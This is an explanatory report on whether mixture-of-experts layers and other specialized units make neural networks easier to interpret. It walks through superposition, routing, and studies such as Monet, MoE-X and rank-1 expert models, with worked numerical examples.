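# Do distinct, specialized units make neural networks easier or harder to interpret?

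## What it means for a network to have distinct units, and for a unit to be legible

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small computing units. The connections between units have adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose how to arrange the units and how to train them, and training sets the weights. Nobody specifies what each unit is for, so developers end up with a working network but no description of what its parts do.

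Interpretability research tries to supply that description. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. A poor choice of parts spoils the later steps, and the right choice is not obvious. A "unit" is any part that researchers choose to explain as a single thing, such as a neuron, a large block of neurons, or a cell in a brain.

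In some networks, the choice of unit seems ready-made because the units differ from one another. Many recent language models send each piece of text to a few of many small networks, called "experts". Other networks have neurons with gates, or modules with roles that a designer assigned, and animal brains contain many types of cell. Such division might let a person say what each part does. It might also just add to what needs explaining, since a full account must cover both the parts and whatever selects among them.

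### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the residual stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every component up to that point (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Because these outputs are added together, researchers can ask what a single component contributed.

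Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token alone. The classic feed-forward part computes

Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the token's vector, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. W₁ compares h with many patterns and gives one number per pattern. σ is often ReLU, which replaces the negative numbers with zero, and W₂ turns the result into an update.

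Each number that comes out of σ is the activation of one neuron. The neuron adds a fixed vector, its column of W₂, scaled by its activation. In a dense layer, every neuron takes part in processing every token, and a dense network has only dense layers.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this is inside a LaTeX formula" (LaTeX is a typesetting system for mathematics). This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property that humans understand. They tentatively preferred to define it as a property for which a large enough network would reliably reserve a neuron. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature inside the network should change the associated behaviour.

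It would be convenient if each neuron were monosemantic, meaning that it responded to only one feature. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. The most famous example, which Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic depends partly on how one defines a concept. A neuron that is active for vans, taxis and sports cars responds to one feature if "car" is a single concept and to three if it isn't.

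The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. A small case shows the mechanism. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and then to recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Take three features, A, B and C, and a vector h with only two entries, which play the part of two neurons. One solution gives A the first neuron to itself and puts B and C on the second neuron in opposite directions:

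- A points along (1, 0)
- B points along (0, 1)
- C points along (0, −1)

If b is zero and only B is present, at strength 0.8, then h is (0, 0.8). Reading h along each direction gives 0 for A, 0.8 for B and −0.8 for C. ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, so the recovery is perfect. If only C is present instead, at strength 0.5, then h is (0, −0.5) and the network recovers C at 0.5. But when B and C occur together at these strengths, they partly cancel, so h is (0, 0.3) and the network recovers B at only 0.3 and C at zero.

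This disturbance between features is called interference, and whether it is worth tolerating depends on how rare the features are. If B and C each occur in one input out of twenty, independently, they occur together in one input out of 400. A network that left C out would get it wrong in one input out of twenty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, concludes that rare features are natural candidates for sharing directions, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions of their own.

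The second neuron in the example is polysemantic, and B and C may have nothing in common. In larger networks, the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, not exact opposites, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. So a large model could in principle hold far more features than neurons. Barez and colleagues still class such superposition as a hypothesis in language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways.

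A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the sharing. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features at a time. In the version that Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) use in *RouterInterp*, an encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer vector z and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

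x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

TopK keeps the largest few entries of z and sets the others to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. In the small example, a good SAE would have three entries in z and would turn (0, −0.5) into "C at 0.5, nothing else". The method requires an extra network for every layer one wants to read, and it replaces the model's own activations with an approximation. Sharkey and colleagues count both among the method's main limits. Models with distinct units are appealing partly because researchers hope to read them without an SAE.

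### A mixture-of-experts layer, step by step

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward part with many smaller or equal-sized ones, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router is a single matrix. Multiplying it by the token's vector x gives one score per expert, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The k experts with the highest scores process the token, the others do nothing, and the layer's output is a weighted sum:

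y = Σ gᵢ · FFNᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

FFNᵢ is the i-th expert and gᵢ is its weight. Details vary by model. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) describes a form that rescales the chosen experts' weights to sum to one again.

Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2, and one token's scores are 1, −1, 2 and 0. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert outputs only two numbers.

| Expert | Score | After softmax | Chosen | Final weight | Output |
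|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | yes | 0.27 | (1, −1) |
| 2 | −1 | 0.03 | no | 0 | not computed |
| 3 | 2 | 0.64 | yes | 0.73 | (2, 0) |
| 4 | 0 | 0.09 | no | 0 | not computed |

The layer's output is 0.73 × (2, 0) + 0.27 × (1, −1), or about (1.73, −0.27), which is added to the residual stream. The router computes new scores for the next token and may select a different pair of experts. The next MoE layer has its own router and experts.

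The active share, the number of experts used per token divided by the number available, is 0.5 here. Real models have smaller shares, meaning their routing is sparser. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) gives 0.25 for Mixtral-8x7B and about 0.06 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Any gain in legibility is a side effect, since developers adopt the design mainly because it limits the computation per token. A model can have a very large number of weights and use few of them on any one token.

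Only the experts a router chooses receive a training signal, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains, so a few experts tend to receive most of the tokens while the rest stay undertrained. Load balancing counters this during training, usually by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. *Sticky Routing* (2026) calculates the penalty by multiplying each expert's share of the assignments by its average softmax value, adding up the products and multiplying the sum by the number of experts. With four experts in even use, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If two of the four split everything equally, it is 4 × 2 × (½ × ½) = 2. Developers have to choose how heavily to weight the penalty, because too little weight has no effect and too much makes the model worse at its task.

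A newer method replaces the penalty with an adjustable bias for each expert. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes this bias as affecting which experts the router selects but not how the layer weights their outputs. Under either method, the router's choices reflect the need to spread tokens evenly across experts as well as the content of the tokens, so any explanation of those choices has to account for both.

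### Ways in which units can differ

In this report, a heterogeneous network is one whose units differ in form, in the inputs they receive, or in the role that someone assigned to them. Different weights alone are not enough, because each neuron in any trained network has its own weights.

Units differ in form when they compute different kinds of function. For example, some neurons might use an activation function other than ReLU, or have a gate, a second signal that lets the neuron's output through or holds it back. Biological cell types also differ in form, since they vary in shape, connections, gene expression and electrical behaviour.

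Each expert in an MoE model typically has the same structure as the dense layer it replaces, and at the start of training the experts differ in little besides their random weights. If they later specialize, it is because the router sent them different tokens and training adjusted them accordingly. So if neurons inside experts turn out to be easier to read than neurons in dense layers, that would be some evidence that dividing up the inputs helps, but it would not show whether a network gains anything from containing several kinds of neuron.

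An assigned role is the role a developer intends part of a network to have. A developer might split a network into modules, which are groups of units with defined boundaries, and label one module "vision" and another "planning". These labels record only the developer's intention, and a module may not perform its intended role after training.

These differences can occur together. Herbst and colleagues note that experts typically consist of gated neurons, so a mixture-of-experts model and an older dense model may differ in the form of their neurons as well as in routing.

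### What there is to read

A unit is legible if a description of it in words lets a person predict when it is active and what it does. The description needed depends on what one is trying to interpret.

Interpreting a single neuron means saying what it represents, and the inputs that activate it may give a different impression from the vector it adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", but the two inputs look unrelated without examining the output.

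Explaining why the router chose an expert is different from explaining what the expert does. One could predict perfectly which tokens go to expert 3 and still not know what expert 3 does with them. A chosen expert may even do very little, since, as Herbst and colleagues point out, its output can be close to zero.

Labels for every neuron and every expert would be useful, but they would not explain how the units together produce an answer, much as a parts list for an engine does not show how the parts drive one another. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, which is a set of components and the connections between them that jointly produce some behaviour. They test a circuit by switching components off or altering them.

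Many tests of a description come down to prediction. A person or a second language model reads the description, marks the tokens on which the unit should be active, and the researcher compares the marks with what happened. A common measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision P, the share of marked tokens that were correct, with recall R, the share of truly active tokens that got a mark:

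F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose an expert processes 50 tokens out of 1,000, and a reader using the expert's description marks 60 tokens, 40 of them correctly. Precision is 0.67, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.73. A reader who marked all 1,000 tokens would score only 0.10, but would score 0.67 if the expert had processed half of the tokens. An F1 of 0.6 can therefore be a good result or worse than marking every token, depending on what share of the tokens the expert processes. When there are many experts, researchers often report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the experts' F1 scores.

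Researchers hold three views on whether distinct units make networks easier to interpret. Herbst and colleagues argue that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic and lets people interpret whole experts as units. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that routing follows from the geometry of a model's internal vectors, so understanding the experts is at least as hard as understanding that geometry, which nobody yet understands. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that a network's own neurons are already mostly legible in both dense and MoE models.

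## The case that dividing a network into specialized units makes it easier to read

Two features can interfere with each other only if they share a unit. In the example above, B and C interfered because both lay along the second neuron. Suppose instead that each had its own neuron in a separate expert, and that a router sent inputs containing B to one expert and inputs containing C to the other. No input would pass through both neurons, so the features could not interfere, and a person reading either neuron would find only one feature.

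A dense network could also give B and C a neuron each, but this often isn't worth the computation, because a dense layer computes every neuron for every token, including the many tokens on which a rare feature is absent. An MoE layer computes a neuron only when the router selects its expert, so it can have many more neurons for the same computation per token. With more neurons, there is less need for features to share them.

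This works less well when an input contains both B and C. If the router picks only one expert, the layer loses the other feature. If it picks both, the two experts process the same input after all, and the layer adds their outputs.

### From competing experts to superposition

Mixtures of experts were first proposed to reduce a different kind of interference, between subtasks during training. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues observed that this interference tends to make a single network learn slowly and generalize poorly. They proposed using several small expert networks and a gating network, the ancestor of today's router, which decides which expert handles each case. An error then changes only the weights of the gating network and the responsible expert.

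For this to work, training has to make the experts divide the work. Suppose the right answer is 10, the gate weights two experts equally, and they output 14 and 4. The blend is 9. If training corrects the blend, it pushes both outputs up, including the 14 that was already too high, so each expert ends up patching the other's errors. Jacobs and colleagues instead charged each expert for its own distance from the answer:

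E = Σ pᵢ (d − oᵢ)²

Here d is the right answer, oᵢ is the output of expert i and pᵢ is its weight from the gate. Now training pulls the 14 down and the 4 up. It also shifts the gate towards the first expert, whose squared error of 16 is below the weighted average of 26. Over time this tends to leave a single expert in charge of each case. (Their simulations used a logarithmic version of the formula, which worked better.)

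"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tests mixtures of small expert networks on four vowels, each described by two sound frequencies. Each expert could draw only one straight line between classes. The mixtures reached the same accuracy as ordinary networks of similar size in about 1,100 passes through the data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400. In one run, one expert separated the vowels of "heed" and "hid" while two others handled the remaining pair. These experts are about as easy to interpret as units can be, because each one's line can be plotted on paper.

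Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, remarked that methods which handle each region of the input separately tend to yield interpretable representations. They trained three experts to identify an object in some trials and to locate it in others. The simplest expert always ended up handling the locating task, which needed only a simple network. But the gate received a signal that named the current task, so the network didn't have to learn to tell the two tasks apart.

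How the experts divide the work depends a good deal on what the gate receives. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) used ten vowels from 75 speakers. When the gate received only the sound frequencies, the experts split the vowels by tongue position. When it received the speaker's identity, they split the speakers roughly into men, women and children. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children, but no expert handled more than 43% of the women. Both divisions make sense to a person.

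These early papers concern interference between weight changes during training. Elhage and colleagues applied the argument to features. They expected that removing superposition from an ordinary model would greatly reduce its performance, at least for a fixed number of neurons. But the real constraint is computation, and MoE models can add neurons without a proportional increase in computation, since neurons for German, for example, needn't run on French text.

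In the earlier example, B and C each occur in one input out of twenty, so a neuron that they share is active on 9.75% of inputs. Two dedicated neurons are active on 5% each, or 10% in total. If a network used computation only for active neurons, splitting the shared neuron would add very little. The small difference comes from the one input in 400 that contains both features, which is where sharing does harm. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected MoE models to have less superposition. They called this estimate too optimistic, since real experts switch on in whole blocks of neurons. They took MoE as a sign that competitive models without superposition might be possible, but did not recommend it as the way to get them.

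### A toy model with a router

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction by adding a router to the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. In this version, each expert has its own weights and short vector, and the router picks which expert reconstructs the list of feature values. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance.

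To measure sharing, they used a quantity called feature dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the direction that stores feature i, Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all the features in the expert, including i itself. In the earlier example, A points along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C along (0, −1). A overlaps only with itself, so its dimensionality is 1 / 1 = 1. B overlaps with itself and with C, which points the opposite way, so its dimensionality is 1 / (1 + 1) = ½. C's is also ½. The three add up to 2, the number of dimensions. If B and C were in different experts, neither would appear in the other's sum, and each would have a dimensionality of 1.

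Chaudhari and colleagues found that the dimensionalities add up to roughly the number of dimensions in both dense and MoE models. For a given number of weights, routing therefore changes how the model uses its capacity but doesn't add any.

The paper's main illustration has 20 features, each present in a tenth of the inputs. A dense model with 6 dimensions stored 10 of them. An MoE model with three experts of 2 dimensions each, which sends each input to one expert, stored 8. In the dense model, any feature could overlap with any other. In the MoE model, some features still overlapped, but only with others in the same expert, so the matrix of overlaps is block-diagonal when the features are grouped by expert.

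The drawback of this separation is that the router picks one expert for the whole input, so the model can't reliably recover any feature that expert doesn't store. With 20 features at these rates, about 61% of inputs contain two or more features.

In a larger comparison, with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total, Chaudhari and colleagues tested a dense model against MoE models of 4, 10 and 20 experts. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as experts were added. The dense model also had the lowest reconstruction loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap shrank with more experts. All these models had the same total number of weights. When the experiment instead matched the number of weights active on each input, adding experts lowered the loss. Whether dividing a model into experts raises the loss therefore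 depends on whether memory or computation is limited.

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the cleaner features to a smaller active share. But the active share was nearly the same in these three MoE models (0.25, 0.2 and 0.25), so the trend among them is evidence about the number and size of experts.

In dense toy models, a slight change in how rare or important a feature is can abruptly change the best solution, for example from ignoring the feature to giving it its own direction. Elhage and colleagues found these phase changes encouraging, because a sharp boundary implies a region with no superposition, and it might be possible to push a model into that region. Chaudhari and colleagues found clear boundaries in every tiny dense model they tried, but mostly gradual transitions in toy MoE models with two or three experts. These results suggest that routing reduces superposition by degrees,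 with no obvious point at which it disappears.

Many experts also had no clean features. In 100 models with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts had none, 387 had one, and a single expert had four. When the router started with a preset group of features assigned to each expert, the number with none fell to 335. In a smaller model where all features were equally important, the experts stored every feature in superposition.

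Chaudhari and colleagues say they use "monosemantic" to mean less superposition, which differs from having readable neurons. For example, two features that point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, so each has a dimensionality of 1 and neither interferes with the other. But both neurons respond to both features, so a person reading either neuron would call it polysemantic. The toy model shows that routing can keep features from overlapping, but it does not show whether routing aligns them with individual neurons. In trained language models, however, Herbst and colleagues report cleaner neurons where routing is sparser.

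### Monet: 262,144 experts per layer

In principle, enough experts would remove superposition entirely. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a model with a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. Such a model needs 190 experts if two of 20 features occur at a time, and more than 75 million if five of 100 do.

No one builds models like that, but Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) went far in that direction in *Monet*. They argue that standard MoE models have too few experts, so each one covers unrelated concepts. Memory limits how many experts a model can have. In PEER, an earlier design whose experts have one neuron each, a million experts would need 4.3 billion weights per layer if the model's vectors had 2,048 entries.

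Monet saves memory by storing experts in halves. In one version, a layer has 512 bottom halves, which process the token's vector, and 512 top halves, which produce the output. Any bottom half can combine with any top half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts from 1,024 stored parts. The router scores bottom and top halves separately, then multiplies the two scores to weight each expert. If bottom half 32 scores 0.6 and top half 49 scores 0.5, expert (32, 49) gets a weight of 0.3. A second version splits each expert into left and right halves and scores higher than the first on most benchmarks.

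These experts are not fully separate, because they share halves. Expert (32, 49), for example, shares its bottom half with 511 others and its top half with another 511. A router that selects two bottom halves and two top halves activates all four combinations, even if some of them don't suit the token.

Park and colleagues tested whether the experts hold separable knowledge by deleting some of them. They assigned an expert to one of 14 academic subjects if the router weighted it at least twice as heavily for that subject as for any other. They then removed each subject's experts in turn and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Removing a subject's experts lowered accuracy in that subject by 5.5 points for chemistry and 4.7 for biology, but by only 1.2 for physics and 0.8 for law. Accuracy in the other subjects seldom changed by more than two points. Monet models of this size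 score about 0.35 on the exam, where guessing gives 0.25, so a five-point drop is a large part of the model's margin over guessing. This small margin also limits how far accuracy in the other subjects could have fallen.

The same procedure worked less well on other models. In OLMoE, a standard MoE model, no expert met the criterion for any subject. In a dense model of similar size, 6% of neurons per subject met the criterion, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts, and removing those neurons did more damage to performance on other subjects.

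The result was much clearer for programming languages. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and measured the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Language removed | Change in that language (points) | Average change in the other five (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
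| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

They also removed the experts whose use correlated with toxic text. On prompts that invite a toxic continuation, removing 4.1% of experts lowered the probability of one from 0.93 to 0.77 without hurting average benchmark scores. Removing 14.4% lowered it to 0.56 and reduced benchmark scores by about one point.

Monet performs slightly worse than a dense model of similar size trained on the same data. The better version of the 4.1-billion-weight model averaged 0.511 on eight benchmarks, against 0.520 for the dense model. By comparison, running Gemma 2 through SAEs on its feed-forward layers cut its average from 0.571 to 0.473. But Monet doesn't save computation the way MoE models usually do. It computes all the expert halves for every token and multiplies the unselected ones by zero, because this is more efficient on real hardware.

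All the deletion tests act on large groups of experts. They usefully show that a model can keep Python apart from PHP, but they don't show that a person could say what expert 48,936 does. Park and colleagues give examples of what individual experts respond to. One responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and another to the same letters in "Bayesian", which is an impressive distinction. But the "Bay Area" expert also responds strongly to "Water" in the names of water authorities in San Diego, El Paso and Florida, so its label is too narrow.

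### MoE-X: choosing the expert with the fewest active neurons

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to the neurons inside experts. An MoE layer is mathematically the same as one very wide dense layer that contains the neurons of all the experts, with each expert's activations multiplied by its routing weight. That weight is zero for every expert not selected, so most of the neurons are off. If width and sparse activity make neurons cleaner, an MoE layer should have an advantage. But the neurons inside a selected expert may still nearly all be active, and an ordinary router isn't designed to favor experts with few active neurons.

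Their design, MoE-X, changes both things. It uses ReLU inside the experts, which sets many neurons to exactly zero, and it sends each token to the experts that should have the fewest active neurons. Counting the active neurons in every expert would defeat the purpose of routing, so MoE-X estimates the count. It treats the weights in each expert as random draws from a bell curve. The input to each neuron then also follows a bell curve, with a mean μ and a spread σ that are cheap to compute, and the expected number of active neurons is

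D · Φ(μ/σ)

D is the number of neurons in the expert, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1 predicts about 325 active neurons and a ratio of −1.5 predicts about 137, so the router would rank the second expert higher. In tests, the correlation between the resulting scores and the actual numbers of active neurons was stronger than −0.95.

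Yang and colleagues tested the design on chess, where the true state of the board is known. They trained small models to predict the text of game records, then measured how well single neurons predict facts about the board. "Coverage" is the F1 score of the best neuron for each fact, averaged over the facts. "Reconstruction" measures how well one can rebuild the board from the neurons. The models in the table have the same number of active weights.

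| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU (as in GPT-2) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, bottom and top halves | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Switch (a standard MoE) | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

GELU is similar to ReLU but smoother, and it rarely outputs exactly zero. Most of the gain in coverage comes from having experts, since Switch already reaches 0.424. MoE-X's special features add almost nothing to coverage but improve reconstruction considerably, mainly through ReLU. Sparse activity alone can't fully explain the gains, because ReLU made both scores worse in the dense model.

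Part of the advantage may come from having more neurons. The standard MoE has eight experts with 2,048 neurons each, or 16,384 in total, while the dense model has 4,096. A score that takes the best neuron for each fact will tend to rise when there are four times as many to choose from.

Monet's low scores count against the claim that more experts mean cleaner units. Yang and colleagues suspect that the routing is the cause. Monet builds each expert's routing score from two scores that other experts also use, so the routing scores depend on one another, which they think prevents the experts from functioning independently. However, they tested neurons inside the experts, weighted by the router, while Park and colleagues make claims about whole experts, so both could be right.

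Yang and colleagues tested readability on ordinary text by having a language model describe a neuron from examples and then judge, from the description alone, which new passages would activate it. On this test, the smaller MoE-X model matched an SAE trained on GPT-2, and the larger one beat it. The smaller model also predicted text better than GPT-2, though it used 180 million active weights to GPT-2's 124 million. Its perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better) was 19.4, against 22.8 for GPT-2 and 18.4 for Switch. Among the larger models, MoE-X did better than Switch, at 14.8 against 15.4, so the more readable design did not consistently predict text worse. MoE-X does, however, require storing all eight experts.

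### Experts with a single neuron

The smallest possible expert, called a rank-1 expert, reads along one direction and writes along one direction. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built a small language model from 8,192 of these experts, with 1,024 in each of eight layers. The router maps each token's vector to a point in a 64-dimensional space where every expert also has a position. It then picks the experts whose positions lie in the direction most similar to the token's. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe the experts as "monosemantic by construction", and hope that positions in the routing space will reveal what each expert does without having to search through example texts.

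To read an expert, Ternovtsii and Bilak compared its output vector with the vector for every word in the vocabulary and listed the ten best matches. One expert's matches included "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another's included London, Paris, Berlin and Rome. To test these labels, they pushed the routing position towards an expert for words about time, which raised the probability of such words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median rise of 321%. The effect varied widely across ten categories, and social words gained only 3%. Rewriting the output vector of a geographic expert cut the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts.

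These are good causal tests, more direct than anything in most interpretability papers on experts. But the geometry matters less to the results than the title suggests, because a model with an ordinary linear router responded to comparable steering. That model also predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 32.8, against 33.9 and 34.6 for the two geometric models. All the models are tiny by current standards, with 76 to 84 million weights, and were trained only on Wikipedia text.

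### Why so few experts are clear specialists

Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected all 8,192 experts themselves and classed about 15% as clear specialists, whose ten words all fit one category. Another 8% convert one kind of thing into another, such as verb stems into endings. They call 12% "garbage collectors", which absorb very common tokens and debris, and class the remaining 65% as moderately polysemantic. The share of clear specialists is low for units that are supposed to be monosemantic by construction.

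The main reason is probably that the construction guarantees less than the phrase implies. A rank-1 expert has one input direction and one output direction, but so does every neuron in a classic dense layer, including the polysemantic neuron in the example with B and C. A single direction can still represent several features. PEER's experts also have a single neuron each, and they scored below the dense model on chess.

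The argument also requires experts to be isolated from one another, and these experts are not. The model applies up to a dozen experts to each token in every layer, so experts regularly process the same input, and a feature can be spread across several of them. The digits from one to nine alone account for a cluster of 36 experts. All the experts also add their outputs to a single residual stream, and every later layer reads the sum. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes interference in the connections between features as a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole, and splitting up the feed-forward layers leaves the shared residual stream in place.

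The 15% figure also depends on how the experts are interpreted. Ten output words show only part of what an expert does, and some experts in the 65% might look coherent to someone who examined the inputs that activate them. Inputs and outputs can give very different pictures, since the input and output directions of 62% of the experts are nearly perpendicular. Even a clear list of words may be a poor guide to when an expert is active. When Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked an expert whose words were all numbers, the probability of number words didn't change on prompts that called for them, because the router rarely chose that expert.

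## The case that specialized units add new things to explain

The number expert that Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked had a clear label, but the label didn't show when the expert would be active. The router determines that, and a dense layer has no router, so explaining an MoE layer means explaining its routing as well as its experts.

There is little reason to expect the boundaries between experts to match the boundaries between functions, which might have made the extra work worthwhile. Developers fix the number and size of the experts before training, and load balancing then pushes every expert towards an equal share of the tokens, but functions aren't all needed equally often. In a layer that uses 8 of 64 experts per token, perfect balance gives each expert 12.5% of the tokens. A function needed on half of all tokens would have to occupy at least four experts, and a function needed on one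 token in a hundred would have to share its expert with something else. So although the experts' weights are separate, a function may be split between experts, or an expert may perform several unrelated functions. Lasy and colleagues propose that a single expert can hold several specialisms in superposition.

### Why similar tokens go to similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick base their argument on how simple the router is. If h is the vector that reaches the router, which they call the token's hidden state, and P is the router's matrix, the scores are Ph. This is a linear map, which means that the difference between two tokens' scores is just P times the difference between their hidden states. If the states are close, the scores must be close too. The bound they prove is

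‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The left side is the distance between the scores of tokens i and j. Π keeps the part of a vector that lies along the main directions of the hidden states, and I − Π keeps the rest. ‖PΠ‖ is the most the router can stretch a vector along those directions. So the scores of two tokens can differ by at most a fixed factor times the distance between their hidden states, plus a remainder that is small if the states lie mostly along the main directions.

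Suppose each hidden state has only two entries, (a, b), and a router gives its two experts the scores a and −a. The stretching factor is √2, or about 1.41. The state (1, 0) gets the scores 1 and −1, and the state (0.9, 0) gets 0.9 and −0.9. The states are 0.1 apart, their scores are about 0.14 apart, and both tokens go to expert 1. But the state (1, 3) also gets the scores 1 and −1, although it is 3 away from (1, 0), because this router ignores the second entry. A router that gives similar states similar scores can therefore also give very different states identical scores.

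Real routers discard most directions in a token's hidden state. A router that turns a vector with 2,048 entries into 64 scores must discard at least 1,984 independent directions, so two tokens can differ in any of those directions and still use the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared pairs of tokens in five models and found that tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, while tokens with different hidden states sometimes had similar scores too.

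However, the bound applies to the scores, not to the final choice of experts. In the example, (0.05, 0) and (−0.05, 0) are also only 0.1 apart, but they go to different experts. Near-ties like this are common in real models. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the top 1,200 of 2,048 directions in the hidden states, the highest-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Explaining why a token used its sixth expert may therefore require explaining very minor components of its hidden state.

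Experts do specialize. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 passages of web text with 100 of mathematics and found that passages with similar hidden states used similar experts. Passages from different collections tended to have less similar states, which would explain why different kinds of text use different experts. The researchers therefore consider experts at least as hard to understand as hidden states, and possibly harder, because different states can share experts.

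This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Every neuron in a dense layer also starts from a linear function of the hidden state, so the same reasoning would apply to neurons. A summary can also be much simpler than the thing it summarizes. A thermometer reading depends on the motion of many molecules, but people can read it without tracking them. The router might likewise pick out a few directions that people can describe. Whether it does is an empirical question, so the case depends mainly on the tests.

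### Where routing departs from what a reader would expect

If routing followed the content of a text, two solutions to the same mathematics problem should use mostly the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 questions from HMMT, a student mathematics competition. They recorded which experts each solution activated in three MoE models and found the smallest set that accounted for 80% of expert use. They compared these sets by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of eight experts that share six have a similarity of 6/10, or 0.6.

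Solutions to the same question by different models scored about 0.6, as did solutions to different questions by the same model. Only repeated solutions to one question by one model scored much higher. So the model mattered about as much as the question.

The figure of 0.6 means little by itself, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how many experts are in each set. If it takes 26 of a layer's 32 experts to reach 80% of use, two random sets will overlap by about 0.68, and if it takes 16, they will overlap by about 0.33. The comparison between conditions is more informative, but all 30 questions are competition mathematics, so the test can't show whether different experts handle mathematics and law. The wording and layout of the text also differ from model to model. If routing depends on those differences, it could be quite easy to interpret for someone who looked at style instead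 of content.

A second difficulty is that the experts a model uses on a prompt are a poor guide to the ones it uses in its response. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave the model Ling-mini pairs of requests that matched in one respect and differed in another, such as the same concept explained in plain or in mathematical language. The model used almost the same experts for both prompts in each pair. Once it began to generate responses, some pairs stayed similar and others diverged sharply, and it was not possible to tell from the prompts which pairs would diverge. This is not very surprising, since the responses contain text that didn't exist when the model processed the prompts, but it means that a study of expert use has to cover whole responses.

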